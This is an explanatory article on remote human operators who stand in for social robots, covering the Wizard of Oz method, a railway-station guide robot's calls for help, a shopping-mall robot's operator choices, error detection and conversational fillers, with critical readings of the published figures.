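# Human operators who take over for social robots: remote speech, canned answers and what people are told

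## What an operator does when a talking robot cannot cope

Social robots talk with people as part of a job, such as greeting visitors, giving directions, recommending goods or keeping someone company. Many of them work with an operator, a person usually out of sight who can control some or all of what the robot says and does. Japanese laboratories were trying out such robots on shoppers and commuters in the 2000s, when software could rarely follow ordinary speech in a noisy place. Visitors to the 2025 World Expo in Osaka still met a robot with a remote operator. The person who talks with the robot, such as a visitor, customer, pupil or householder, is called the interaction partner.

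In a simple invented example, a robot stands in the entrance hall of a city library. Over the noise of a school party, a man asks it who would have the glasses his daughter left somewhere upstairs. The robot asks him to repeat the question. He does, more loudly, but the software again can't make out what he said, so a panel turns red on a screen in a back office. The operator there, who has been listening on headphones, clicks on "lost property". The robot lifts an arm towards the stairs and tells the man to try the desk on the first floor. He thanks the robot and goes up.

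### The steps of a spoken exchange

To answer the man unaided, the robot has to get several steps right. The microphone must pick up his voice and not the children's. The speech recogniser, the software that turns speech into words, must produce something close to what he said. Other software must work out that he wants a place to ask, not an optician, and choose a reply. The robot must then speak the reply with a gesture that points the right way. An early mistake can carry through to the reply. If the recogniser had returned "classes" for "glasses", the robot might have sent him to an evening course. This would be an undetected error, one the robot does not detect, so the panel in the back office would have stayed dark.

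Sakai, Kawata and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*, describe how pairs of small robots at an Osaka aquarium interpreted visitors' remarks and composed replies in 2021. The program searched each remark for words on a prepared list, such as "yes" or "dislike", and classified it as agreement or disagreement. It then put an item's name into a template that also set where the robots looked and how they moved. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to compose text of their own, have since taken over much of this work. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that use such models. In the most common arrangement, a recogniser turns speech into text, the model writes a reply, and a synthesiser voices it.

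The remaining weak point is hearing, at least in public. Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues built the audio system for the Expo robots and describe it in *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026). In a laboratory test with one speaker and simulated background noise, their recogniser got 7.18% of characters wrong, slightly better than the 7.87% with a hand-held microphone. In the Expo pavilion, among other exhibits and occasional heavy rain, it picked up most conversational speech but missed some visitors who spoke too quietly or turned to face a second robot. Privacy rules kept the team from collecting data there, so the pavilion result is based on their observations.

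### Three ways of standing in

An operator can replace only the speech recogniser. She listens, types what the speaker said or clicks on the matching word, and lets the program choose the reply. This takes little judgement, but she needs time to hear the sentence out and enter it. Her most likely mistake is to mishear. She hears only what the microphone sends, and Lala and colleagues point out that raw sound from a microphone array makes it very difficult for a remote operator to pick one voice out of the noise. They cleaned the signal and placed each voice to the left or right in the operator's headphones, according to where the speaker stood.

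In the library, the operator listened and picked the robot's reply. Before the robot went on duty, somebody had drawn up an answer list, which pairs things people are likely to say with a canned answer or another behaviour. A canned answer is a reply that someone wrote or recorded in advance, often with a matching gesture. One click starts the speech and any gesture together, so this is usually the quickest way to stand in for the robot, if the list is short enough to search. An answer list also lets people who are not engineers decide beforehand what a robot may say. In *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*, Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova describe therapists and teachers who prepare a robot's behaviours between sessions. They call this offline teleoperation.

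When a list of canned answers doesn't cover a question, the operator picks the closest entry, and the robot says it in the same tone as a right answer. For example, a list might cover lost property but not glasses left in a reading room that closed an hour ago. Kanda, Shiomi and colleagues (2010), in *A Communication Robot in a Shopping Mall*, counted the need for "unexpected miscellaneous knowledge" among the major difficulties of building their robot.

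Remote speech removes that limit. The operator speaks or types, and the robot says the words, often in its own voice. Low-level control can be too slow for conversation. In *Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station*, Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues gave their operator direct control of the robot's utterances, wheels and joints, but the operator rarely used it because so much input caused delay. Talking is faster, and it suits explanations that nobody prepared. At the aquarium, the operators talked through a voice changer. Laboratory members had already recorded the robot's automatic lines with the same shift in pitch, because Sakai and colleagues wanted the voice to stay consistent when a person took over. This also left visitors little chance of noticing the change.

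An operator using remote speech can get the facts or the tone wrong, or make a promise the library will not keep, and nobody checks what she says beforehand. She may also join in the middle of a conversation. Each aquarium operator looked after two booths, and the shortest gap between leaving one visitor and starting with the next was nine seconds, which is hardly enough time to take in what the next visitor has already said.

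With all of these methods, operators struggle to keep up with the pace of conversation. People tend to prefer a robot to reply after about a second, but an operator who must hear the question, decide and act will seldom be that quick. In written comments, some visitors to the station robot complained of long waits. Shiomi and colleagues suggested that the robot fill the pause by saying "etto", the Japanese equivalent of "well...".

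Language models give operators an option between choosing a canned answer from a list and speaking through a microphone. At the Expo, the operator spoke through one small robot while a second, automatic robot stood beside it. The operator could press one of three buttons to make the second robot ask the visitor for more details, suggest something different or back the operator up, and GPT 4.1 wrote the line. Wang and colleagues mention another arrangement, in which experimenters approve each reply from a language model before the robot speaks it. This adds reading time to every turn but gives a person the final decision.

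### How much the robot does by itself

Under full remote control, a person makes all the decisions. Goodrich and colleagues quote Sheridan's 1992 definition of teleoperation as "direct and continuous control". They also name two standing problems with it: the lag between a command and the robot's response, and the difficulty of knowing from sensors alone what is happening around the robot. A fully autonomous robot has no operator to fall back on. A semi-autonomous robot acts by itself most of the time and hands some decisions to an operator.

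A semi-autonomous robot needs rules for passing control between its software and the operator. "Takeover" means both the moment the operator takes over decisions the robot would otherwise make and the period during which the operator makes them. The handback returns control to the robot's software. The software can start a takeover by sending an operator request, a signal to the operator to take control. In the library, this signal was the red panel.

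At the aquarium, the operator started the takeover by pressing a button. The two robots then held a short scripted exchange that summed up the visitor's tastes and led into a recommendation, after which the operator's microphone opened. When she had finished, she pressed the button again and the software carried on the conversation. On average, 81 seconds passed between the two presses, and the operator's own conversation took up 45 of them. Much of the rest presumably went on the scripted exchange, which gave the operator time but took up the visitor's. The station robot had a simpler rule, under which the operator kept control until the exchange with that visitor was over. The aquarium's rule takes less of the operator's attention, but the software has to resume a conversation that a person has just been conducting.

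The boundaries between these levels are not firm. Wang and colleagues classify the experimenter who approves each reply under teleoperation, although a language model wrote the words, and they classify some robots with hidden human controllers as semi-autonomous. A single label also can't show that a robot moves by itself while a person does all its talking. Identifying whether a person or a program carries out each step of the exchange is more informative.

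### The Wizard of Oz method

Hidden operators were a research tool before anyone proposed them as part of a service. In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person simulates abilities that a machine lacks, so that researchers can see how people behave with a system that does not exist yet. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's 1900 novel, whose wizard turns out to be an ordinary man behind a screen. Kelley, in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, recalls coining the term around 1980 during dissertation work at Johns Hopkins University, where a curtain hid the experimenter from the participants. *The Wizard of Oz technique*, a handbook entry on spoken-language systems, says that nobody knows who first used the name. Kelley's account of the name is probably right, because it is specific and supported by publications from 1983 and 1984. The practice itself is older, as Kelley credits Randy Ford with an earlier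 study in the same laboratory that also relied on an experimenter in the loop.

Kelley aimed to make the wizard unnecessary. Participants typed requests to a computerised calendar, and at first the experimenter interpreted all of them. Kelley used what people typed to extend the program's dictionaries and grammar, and the program gradually took over the interpreting. After 16 trials the dictionaries had almost stopped growing, and the program recognised more than 90% of the input. This was easier because people use a narrow range of language when keeping a calendar.

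*Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) argues that the Wizard of Oz process is complete only when developers have removed the human operator, or wizard, from the system, and that robot research has largely lost this purpose. Earlier figures from Riek (2012) support this. *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI* reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction from 2001 to 2011, and only 24.1% of them reported using the method in repeated rounds of improvement. Wang and colleagues found that the technique is still prevalent even with language models available, now partly to compensate for unreliable models.

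In the same review, Riek found that only 3.7% of the experiments reported measuring the errors of the wizard (the hidden operator), and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. Most (90.7%) constrained what the wizard could make the robot do, but only 11% constrained what the wizard could recognise. In most of these experiments, the robot therefore had a limited repertoire but human understanding, a combination that no machine of the time had. The results are a poor guide to how people would get on with the robot alone, though they may be a better guide to how people would get on with a robot that keeps its operator.

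### When the operator stays

A working fallback differs from an experiment in that it keeps the operator. Shiomi and colleagues had no plan to make their station robot autonomous in the near future. They expected operators to go on handling most of the language, and hoped that automating the rest would let a few operators control hundreds of robots. Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, call what the wizard does "hidden work". It stays hidden for an hour or so in an experiment, but can stay hidden for as long as a service runs.

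Experiments also give researchers a chance to explain the deception afterwards. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) notes that researchers run the method either with participants' prior knowledge or with a low level of deception, and Kelley hopes that deceived participants always learn the truth at the debriefing. *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), a study of small talk by a robot, recommends warning participants of possible deception in advance or, at the very least, debriefing them thoroughly. The man in the library gets no warning, and he is up the stairs within seconds, with nobody assigned to follow him and explain. Disclosure, which means telling the person talking to the robot that an operator may be listening or answering, therefore has to happen before or during the conversation.

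Koizumi, Kanda and colleagues at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, ran an early trial outside the laboratory, described in *Preliminary Field Trial for Teleoperated Communication Robots* (2006). They put a "teleoperated communication robot" in a shopping centre. An operator handled all its language, which avoided automatic speech recognition, while its nonverbal behaviour was meant to be automatic. The team wanted to know whether ordinary people would accept such a robot, and reported a positive outlook along with technical problems still to solve. Acceptance is a modest test, since shoppers can enjoy a robot that gives them wrong directions, but it was sensible to test it before building anything more elaborate.

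Judging such a robot more fully means asking whether the takeover works, what the person talking to it believes, and who is in charge. A takeover works only if it begins before the person leaves, the operator answers correctly, and the software can carry on after the operator hands back control.

Yamaoka, Kanda and colleagues, in *Interacting with a Human or a Humanoid Robot?*, told some participants that a program controlled a robot and others that a person did. Two-thirds felt that they were interacting with the robot itself, and what they had been told did not affect their enjoyment. The other third felt that a person was behind the machine, and they enjoyed the encounter less and ended it sooner if they had been told that someone was operating the robot. But the encounters consisted of eye contact and touch, and people may care more about who is there when they are confiding something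 in words.

An operator may have only limited control over what a robot says. Someone who picks from a list chooses among sentences that somebody else wrote, and the Expo operator could prompt the second robot but not control its words. At the railway station, the operator did not follow a conversation until the software requested help, so a wrong answer that the software classed as right reached the traveller uncorrected.

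## A station guide that called for help

For six days, a humanoid robot named Robovie gave directions to passengers at a Japanese railway station. In some time slots it worked alone and in others it could call an operator, so the trial directly measures how much a hidden person adds. *A semi-autonomous communication robot* (2008), presented in Amsterdam that March, reported that the robot requested help in 85% of the situations that called for it, that the operator controlled it for only 25% of the time, and that it correctly guided 68% of passengers. Shiomi and colleagues published the underlying counts in a 2011 journal article. The counts support the third figure fairly well but make the first two look less impressive.

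### The robot and the station

The station was the terminus of a line between the city centre and its residential districts, with four to seven trains an hour. Most passengers came down the stairs from the platform and found the robot in front of them. They were mainly commuters and students on weekdays, while families came to see the robot at weekends.

Robovie stands 120 cm tall, weighs 40 kg and has a head, two arms and a wheeled base. Much of its sensing equipment was in the building. Pressure sensors covered a floor area of 4 by 8 metres, and software used them to estimate where people stood, with an average error below 21 cm. The robot used these estimates to approach people and to point in the right direction from wherever it and the visitor were. It spoke louder when a sound-level meter registered more than 70 decibels. Six ceiling cameras gave the operator a view of the scene.

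The robot collided with no one, even when more than 15 people crowded around it. Conversation was harder. The robot could give directions to 38 nearby places, but its speech recogniser had a dictionary of only about 100 words, including place names and greetings, and a simple grammar for combining them.

### Three layers of control

Shiomi and colleagues divided control of the robot into three layers, adapting the design researcher Donald Norman's model of human behaviour. The bottom, "reactive" layer moved the robot's eyes when someone touched it. It also stopped the wheels and motors if the bumper hit something or a motor overloaded.

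The behavioural layer came next and held short programs called situated modules, each written for one situation, such as greeting a visitor, offering a handshake or explaining the way to the bus stop. A set of 1,311 "episode rules" determined which module could follow which, so that the robot greeted someone before offering directions.

The top layer, called reflective, consisted of the operator, who interpreted what visitors said, and the developers, who wrote new modules when the old ones fell short. For example, visitors often asked for vending machines that stood a few metres away in plain sight. Nobody had thought to include directions to them, so the developers added these during the trial.

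The operator's screen had two windows. One listed the robot's modules, and the other showed a sphere that turned red when the software requested an operator. As with a canned answer, one click on a module started both the words and the gesture. The operator had more than two hours of training.

### What triggered an operator request

The software could not directly detect when it had misunderstood someone, so it relied on indirect signs in the hardware, visitors' words and the sequence of the robot's own behaviours.

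| Trigger | Likely reason |
|---|---|
| The robot offers directions twice and detects no answer | The visitor is not interested, or the recogniser missed the reply |
| The robot performs more than ten behaviours without giving directions | The visitor departs from the usual sequence, for instance by ignoring the handshake and touching the robot's shoulder |
| The robot offers directions three or more times in a row | The directions keep failing, or the visitor enjoys asking |
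| The recogniser picks up a phrase such as "That's not right" or "I don't understand" | The robot gave a wrong or confusing answer |
| A motor overloads, or a touch sensor reports contact for more than five seconds | Something is obstructing the robot, someone is holding on to it, or a part is faulty |

The rules about sequences of behaviour were necessary because people rarely complain. Shiomi and colleagues note that most visitors who notice a wrong answer leave. The rule about complaints is also weak because the recogniser has to recognise the complaint after misrecognising the question.

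In the team's example of a takeover, the robot greets a visitor and asks where he is going. The recogniser detects no answer, so the robot asks again and the sphere on the operator's screen turns red. The visitor says he would like to go to the bus stop, and the operator hears this and selects the matching module. Asking again gives the operator a few seconds to start listening. Nobody has told the visitor about the operator, so it seems to him that the robot understood his second answer.

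The same rules helped with children. Many were nervous around the robot and said nothing for more than ten seconds, even when their parents urged them to speak. The operator could then make the robot repeat its offer or try something else.

### Directions with and without the operator

When the robot worked alone, it gave correct directions to 29.9% of 77 visitors. With an operator on call, it did so for 68.1% of 91 visitors. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 24 to 52 percentage points. This interval is probably too narrow, because it treats visitors as independent. The conditions alternated by time slot, so everyone in a slot shared the same crowd and noise, and members of a family were hardly independent either. Still, the interval would have to be much wider to cast doubt on the 38-point gap.

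The standard for success was lenient, since a visitor who asked about several places counted as a success if the robot gave correct directions to one of them. Many visitors also did not need directions and wanted to see what the robot could do. Some, though, seemed to really want to find the bus stop or shopping mall they asked about, and they thanked the robot and left.

The success rates may leave out some visitors. Shiomi and colleagues collected 77 questionnaires from visitors who met the robot alone and 91 from visitors in the other condition, and the success rates are based on the same numbers of visitors. Either every visitor filled in a questionnaire, including the children, or the trial counted only those who did. If it counted only those, both rates would omit people who walked off in a hurry or in annoyance.

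On the questionnaires, visitors gave the robot with an operator higher marks for its explanations, for how well it understood them and for how natural its behaviour was. They rated its safety about the same with or without the operator. The marks for understanding reflect, at least in part, how well the operator understood the visitors, though the visitors could not have known that.

The trial had no condition in which the operator controlled the robot from start to finish. Shiomi and colleagues expect that full control would have raised the success rate, since in many of the remaining failures the visitor left before the operator took over. Without that condition, it is unclear how much of the remaining 32% was due to the request mechanism and how much to visitors whom no operator could have helped.

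### Why the robot understood so little

Speech recognition caused most of the failures when the robot worked alone. The system detected 1,571 sentences during the trial and got the meaning of 334 of them (21.3%) right. That count excludes sentences too quiet to detect, so the system got an even smaller share of everything visitors said right. In the laboratory, the team had measured word accuracy of over 90% with background noise of 70 dBA (decibels adjusted for human hearing). The station was usually no louder, at 65 to 70 dBA.

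The laboratory figure may be too high. Shiomi and colleagues cite an earlier paper for it, but *Robust Speech Recognition System for Communication Robots in Real Environments* (Ishi, Matsuda and colleagues, 2006) reports a slightly lower figure of over 80% at 70 dBA, and 73% for adults recorded in a real noisy place. That robot had twelve microphones in its chest, whereas the station system used a directional microphone. The measures also differ, because the laboratory tests scored individual words and the station trial scored whether the meaning was right, but the station's 21.3% is still far below 73%.

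Much of the fall came from how people phrased things. Only 51.3% of visitors' utterances fitted the recogniser's dictionary and grammar. It could handle "Would you tell me the route to Kyoto?" but had difficulty with "Tell me how to go to Kyoto", because that wording was not in its grammar. It also failed on "Would you tell me the route to Osaka?", because Osaka was not in its dictionary. Even among the utterances that fitted, the recogniser got at most about 41% right, assuming all 334 correct results came from them. Shouting children, soft voices and changing noise presumably account for much of the rest of the fall.

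Current recognisers are not limited to a short list of permitted sentences, which removes the largest obstacle. Many of them still have trouble with noise. In *Talking to Robots*, Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025) tested four leading recognisers and found word error rates of 19% to 31% on noisy recordings. Some of those recordings were of people with dementia, so noise was not the only difficulty. The Expo system that Lala and colleagues built did better in its laboratory test. A robot with that system would very likely need its operator less often than Robovie did, but it would still need a way to recognise when it needed help.

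### Late calls and false calls

To assess the requests, Shiomi and colleagues counted the robot as needing help when a person looked at it in silence for 10 seconds after it had spoken, or asked it for directions twice. This happened 85 times. The software called the operator within 10 seconds in 32 cases (37.6%) and within 20 seconds in 61 cases (71.8%, though the published figure is 72.9%). By the time the visitor left, it had called in 72 cases (84.7%, as published), and it never called in the other 13.

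A request counted as correct even if the software sent it just before the visitor walked away. Of the 72 calls, 11 came after more than 20 seconds, and after each call the operator still had to listen and choose a module. This helps explain why visitors still left before getting help, even though the software requested it in most cases where it was needed. The 37.6% figure is probably more relevant to a passenger on the way to a bus.

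The team also counted 490 situations in which the robot did not need an operator. The software called one anyway in 23 of them, or 4.7%, because of recognition errors or noise in the floor and touch sensors. The 490 situations included times when nobody had stood on the floor sensors for more than three seconds. Since only 91 people used the robot in this condition, most of the situations must have been of that kind, in which it is easy for the software to avoid a needless call.

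An operator would care more about how many of the calls were worth answering. Of the 95 calls, 72 were justified and 23, about a quarter, were false. The operator had only one robot to look after and just had to glance at the cameras after each false call. False calls would matter more to an operator looking after several robots, because answering one might keep a visitor waiting at another robot.

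Robots that use language models still have difficulty detecting trouble in a conversation. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes about 16 hours of conversations between people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both of which used language models. Two people who had studied how the systems were supposed to behave marked 414 errors, such as interrupting the user, failing to respond or misunderstanding what the user wanted. The challenge's organisers then trained a simple detector on users' faces, head movements and speech. In 20 sessions held back for testing, it caught 39.5% of the errors and raised 163 false alarms, or about eight per session. Two teams in the challenge did better.

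Robovie's 84.7% is much higher than 39.5%, but it came from an easier test. In the station trial, Shiomi and colleagues looked for ten seconds of silence or a repeated question, which are obvious signs of trouble. The markers in the later study also included errors to which the user did not react.

### Two ways of counting the operator's time

The operator controlled the robot for 11,527 seconds, a little over three hours. The published figure of 25% is the operator's share of the whole experiment, which lasted 45,900 seconds. People interacted with the robot for only 20,078 of those seconds, and the operator was in control for 57% of that time.

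The 25% is useful for planning shifts at that station, but it would rise or fall with the number of trains arriving, even if the robot stayed the same. The 57% is a better measure of how far the robot could manage a conversation by itself, which was not very far. At 25%, one person might look after four such robots, but with every robot busy, the 57% applies and one person could look after fewer than two.

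Some of the 57% is due to a rule that the operator kept control until the visitor had finished. Many visitors stayed after getting directions to try out the robot, and the operator presumably kept control during small talk and games that the software could have handled.

At the success rate the robot achieved alone, about 27 of the 91 visitors would have received correct directions without the operator. The operator therefore added about 35 successes, one for roughly every five and a half minutes of control. A clerk at an information desk could probably have answered the same questions in less time. Shiomi and colleagues planned to improve the robot by using the recordings to extend the recogniser's language model and the operator's choices to refine the order of the robot's behaviours.

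### Errors that called nobody

All the request rules depend on something going visibly wrong. If a passenger asks for the bus stop and the recogniser returns the name of a shopping centre, the robot points towards the shopping centre, explains the way and says goodbye. It has received an answer, so it does not break the rule about silence, and it has offered directions only once, after a normal number of behaviours, so none of the request rules applies. The sphere on the operator's screen does not turn red, and the operator never hears the mistake.

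Shiomi and colleagues report that the speech recogniser often missed an utterance or rejected it for not fitting the language model, and the robot then sent its request for an operator's help as planned. In other cases the recogniser accepted a wrong result, and the robot gave mistaken directions without the system detecting a problem. They give no count of these undetected errors.

The 84.7% score leaves out most visitors who were given wrong directions. The team counted the robot as needing help only when a visitor stood in silence or asked for directions repeatedly, so a visitor who believed the wrong directions and walked away was not counted. The robot's rules for requesting help also included silence and repeated requests, so a high score was likely from the start. The 68.1% success rate is more informative here because it counts a visitor who received only wrong directions as a failure,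 although it counts a visitor who received one wrong answer and one right one as a success.

A stricter recogniser would produce fewer undetected errors. The recogniser that Ishi and colleagues describe gives each result a confidence score and passes on only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold would replace some wrong answers with silence, and repeated silence triggers a call to the operator. A higher threshold would also reject some correct results, so the operator would have more to do and more visitors would have to wait.

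Another approach is to watch the visitor for signs that something is wrong, which can work well when the error is in plain view. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup. The robot made 43 errors, including some unplanned ones, and people visibly reacted to all but one. They grimaced at 21% of the errors and never at other times, and they stepped in to help the robot after 44%. Smiles were useless as a signal, because people smiled about as often when nothing had gone wrong.

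A station guide would get less help from such reactions. The first reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error, by which time a passenger who had been given directions may have left. People on their own also volunteered information about only 15% of the errors they saw, compared with 96% for groups. The larger difference is that anyone can see that a coffee machine has no cup under it, but a passenger who asks for directions doesn't know the way and so may not notice a mistake.

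People may also keep quiet about mistakes they do notice. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) had 40 people talk with a robot that explained recipes and made deliberate conversational errors, such as interrupting or saying something irrelevant. After each exchange, the participants pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake. The team's best computer model did no better than chance at predicting these answers from video of the participants' faces. The same method worked on short clips of people looking obviously confused, which suggests that the participants' faces showed little sign of what they had noticed.

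Human raters did hardly better with the recipe conversations. Seventeen people watched 20 silent clips, and on average only half of them spotted any given mistake. The raters heard neither the robot nor the participant, so an operator with headphones would have more information. The button may also have given participants less reason to show annoyance. Still, the experiment casts doubt on whether an operator could supervise a robot by watching its visitors on a screen.

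Newer recognisers could make one kind of undetected error more common. Robovie's silence rule worked because the recogniser often returned nothing when it failed. Pekarek Rosin and colleagues found that current recognisers sometimes return words that nobody said, especially when the speaker says only a single word. On recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate, many of which were syllables or short words, the recognisers made more errors than there were words to recognise. A passenger who answers "Where are you going?" with one word gives the recogniser similarly short input. If it returns a phrase the passenger never said, the software will treat that phrase as an answer instead of reporting silence.

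Janssens and colleagues recommend that designers have the robot ask people for feedback when it needs it. At the station, the robot could have said "The bus stop?" and waited for a yes before pointing. This would add a turn to every conversation, and the recogniser would have to tell a yes from a no. But the passenger could correct a wrong destination immediately. Without the question, he might not discover that the directions were wrong until he had left the station.

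## A shopping-mall guide whose operator chose from lists of answers

Kanda and colleagues put Robovie, the type of robot that had guided passengers at the station, in a shopping mall for 25 days. They published a first account in 2009 and a longer journal article in 2010. An operator listened to every conversation and so could notice mistakes without relying on the software. The operator mostly chose from lists on a screen, and the team counted the choices. The counts show how much of the robot's conversation depended on a person, and for what.

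The robot chatted with shoppers, recommended shops and pointed the way to them. Floor sensors detected people nearby, and radio-frequency tags let the software identify visitors who had signed up for one. The developers had prepared 1,759 behaviours and 1,015 rules for moving between them. The robot could give directions to 134 destinations, compared with 38 at the station. It had 2,642 conversations, an average of 105.7 a day.

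### Hearing, choosing and typing

Most of the time, the operator did the work of a speech recogniser. When a visitor answered the robot's question, the operator clicked on the word she had heard in an on-screen list fitted to that question. A list for "Where are you going?", for example, would need place names, while one for a yes-or-no question would need little more than two buttons. The software then applied its rules to the chosen word as if a recogniser had supplied it. The lists can stay short as long as the robot asks the questions and visitors answer only what it asks.

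Visitors sometimes asked for things the robot's rules did not cover. When one asked about children's shoes, the robot had a suitable behaviour, but its rules did not lead to it, so the operator chose the next behaviour herself. Choosing a behaviour takes more knowledge than clicking on a word, because the operator has to know roughly what the robot can already say.

Sometimes the robot had no suitable prepared answer, as when someone asked for a Japanese restaurant, so the operator typed a reply and the robot spoke it. This was remote speech, the only one of the operator's three roles in which she composed the words herself.

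Kanda and colleagues had their operators intervene as little as possible, even if some questions went unanswered. The rule makes sense for a team that wants the robot to need less help later, since an operator who answers everything hides the gaps in the software. It was less helpful to shoppers, whose questions could go unanswered while an operator who may well have known the answer was listening.

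### Two or three choices per conversation

After the tenth day, the operator intervened about 269 times a day, almost always to supply a word.

| What the operator did | Times a day | Share of interventions | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the word a visitor had said | 254.2 | 94.4% | 2.4 times per conversation |
| Chose the robot's next behaviour | 13.4 | 5.0% | Once in about 8 conversations |
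| Typed a missing answer | 1.7 | 0.6% | Once in about 62 conversations |

The last column is approximate, because it divides the load after day 10 by the average number of conversations over the whole trial.

A speech recogniser as accurate as the operator would have removed about 94% of her interventions. The proportion of time saved would have been smaller, since finding a behaviour or typing a sentence takes longer than clicking on a word. If a click took three seconds, a search ten and a typed answer thirty, supplying words would still account for about four-fifths of the time spent intervening. To make these interventions, the operator also had to follow every conversation, including the parts in which she did nothing.

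The 1.7 typed answers a day are a poor measure of how often the robot lacked an answer, because they count only the questions the operator chose to answer, under a rule that discouraged answering.

### Turning the operator's choices into rules

The station team had planned to use the operator's choices to improve its robot, and the mall team did this during the trial. When an operator chose a behaviour herself, her choice showed which rule was missing. Developers could then add a rule linking a question about children's shoes to the right behaviour. They could also save a typed answer as a canned answer for the next person who asked. Kanda and colleagues used the operators' input to make the robot more autonomous, and report that teleoperation gradually decreased.

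This method addresses only the two rarer kinds of intervention. A new rule sets how the software responds to the words "children's shoes", but a person or a machine still has to recognize those words first. Even if the developers had filled every gap in the robot's knowledge, the operator would still have had to supply about 254 words a day.

The log also has gaps. When the operator left a question unanswered, the log recorded no choice for the developers to copy, so the rule of intervening as little as possible slowed the learning it was presumably meant to help. It also doesn't show whether the visitor found the shop. If an operator picked the wrong behaviour and a developer turned that choice into a rule, the robot would repeat the mistake on its own.

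A later mall robot from the same laboratory used an operator mainly to listen to visitors. *Recommendation effects of a social robot for advertisement-use context* (Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues) describes a robot that gave directions and printed coupons, with 141 behaviours, 233 rules and 101 destinations. The operator listened to visitors' replies and pressed the matching button. She also decided when to begin a conversation by watching for people who greeted the robot or stood within three metres of it for more than three seconds.

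### Filling the operator's pauses

Visitors had to wait while the operator chose an answer from a list, so the mall robot covered some of these pauses with conversational fillers, short expressions that signal an answer is coming. The idea rests on experiments in *How quickly should communication robots respond?* (Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues, 2008). People rated replies highest after one second, and the ratings levelled off at two seconds. In a second experiment, a robot that said "etto" before a late answer made a better impression than the delay alone would have. An operator can start a filler before she knows what the answer will be, because it doesn't commit the robot to anything.

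Robots that use language models also keep visitors waiting. Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots*, tried to shorten the wait with a small guide robot in a mall. Their software used the sound of the visitor's voice to predict when the visitor was about to finish speaking, instead of relying only on an online speech recogniser to detect the end of the sentence. The average response time fell from 2.14 to 1.15 seconds. Visitors also rated the conversation as smoother, but the ratings are less certain than the timing result because each version ran for a single day and was rated by only 15 people.

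In January 2026, some of the same researchers returned to fillers in *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation* (Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira, 2026), which compared three ways of answering over three weekdays in a mall. Without a filler, the robot took an average of 2.45 seconds to start speaking. With a fixed filler such as "I see", it started after 0.94 seconds and paused for another 0.74 seconds before the answer. In the third version, a language model wrote a short opening to suit the question, such as "The burger shop, ..." for someone who had mentioned McDonald's. With these openings, the robot started after 1.15 seconds and then paused for 0.43 seconds.

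The silences total about 1.7 seconds with the fixed filler and 1.6 with the tailored opening, which is hardly a difference. The tailored openings also went wrong in 20 of 251 cases, mostly because they were fragments or vague questions. One visitor asked where to find the clothing shop Uniqlo, and the robot replied, "Are you looking for something?" The questionnaires showed no clear preference, though with 30 per version they could easily have missed a modest one. On this evidence, a plain "I see" works about as well and doesn't depend on understanding the question.

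### Questions that a list does not cover

For *What should we know to develop an information robot?*, Satake (2015) interviewed two employees of a mall's information desk and 21 visitors to find out what a mall guide needs to know. Nearly all the visitors expected directions, and three-quarters expected recommendations. They might name an item such as a phone charger, a category such as Japanese restaurants, or a feature such as a good view, rather than a shop. Others named something they wanted to do or how they felt, as in "I'm hungry".

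Satake's robot therefore had a database that linked 201 places to the things people could buy or do there, and to 3,345 nicknames, about 17 for each place. About 71% of the 435 requests people made in the field used a name or nickname, so a robot that knew only the names of places would have failed with more than a quarter of the requests, however well it heard them. Kanda's operator dealt with such requests by choosing a behaviour or typing, while Satake's developers tried to deal with them in advance.

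To test the database separately from speech recognition, Satake had the operator type only the words that visitors spoke, without adding any knowledge. If someone asked for a "place for lunch", the operator could not change this to "restaurant" to help the software. The robot answered 96.6% of the requests correctly. Three of the 15 failures were typing mistakes, and eight came from a missing nickname.

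In an earlier test with an automatic recogniser instead of an operator, the robot had answered only 19.8% of 81 requests correctly. The tests involved different visitors, but that could hardly explain a gap of 77 percentage points. The result was about as poor as the recogniser's at the station, although only 2.5% of the requests failed because their wording fell outside the prepared vocabulary and grammar. The software rejected its results for another 30.9% as unreliable, and some of those requests may also have been worded unexpectedly. Still, the larger vocabulary had clearly not solved the problem of noise.

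A gap in the database could also make the robot say something false, because its rule was to tell visitors that a thing was not in the mall whenever nothing matched their request. A visitor who used an unlisted nickname for a shop would have been told that the shop was not there. An operator allowed to use her own knowledge would have noticed the mistake, but one allowed only to type words would have had to let it stand.

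The desk staff also dealt with lost children and lost property, made announcements across the mall, and checked that an item belonged to the person claiming it. Satake left these tasks out of the robot's job. A canned answer can send a lost child's parent to the desk, but someone there still has to make the announcement.

The most common failure, though, involved people who asked nothing. At first the robot waited for a request, as the desk staff do. One man stopped in front of it, walked round to its side and back while the robot turned to face him, and left after 30 seconds of silence. Across 238 encounters, the robot provided suitable information in 54.4% of those where it waited and 69.0% of those where it first explained that it could give directions and recommendations. In a further 205 encounters, it made the same introduction and then asked a question. It succeeded in 69.4% of encounters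 when it asked the open question of what kind of recommendation people wanted, and in 84.5% when it asked the narrower question of where they were going.

Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, found a similar benefit in a laboratory restaurant with 120 participants. People enjoyed talking with a robot waiter more when it told them beforehand what it could do and that it might misunderstand them. Explanations given only after a misunderstanding made no clear difference.

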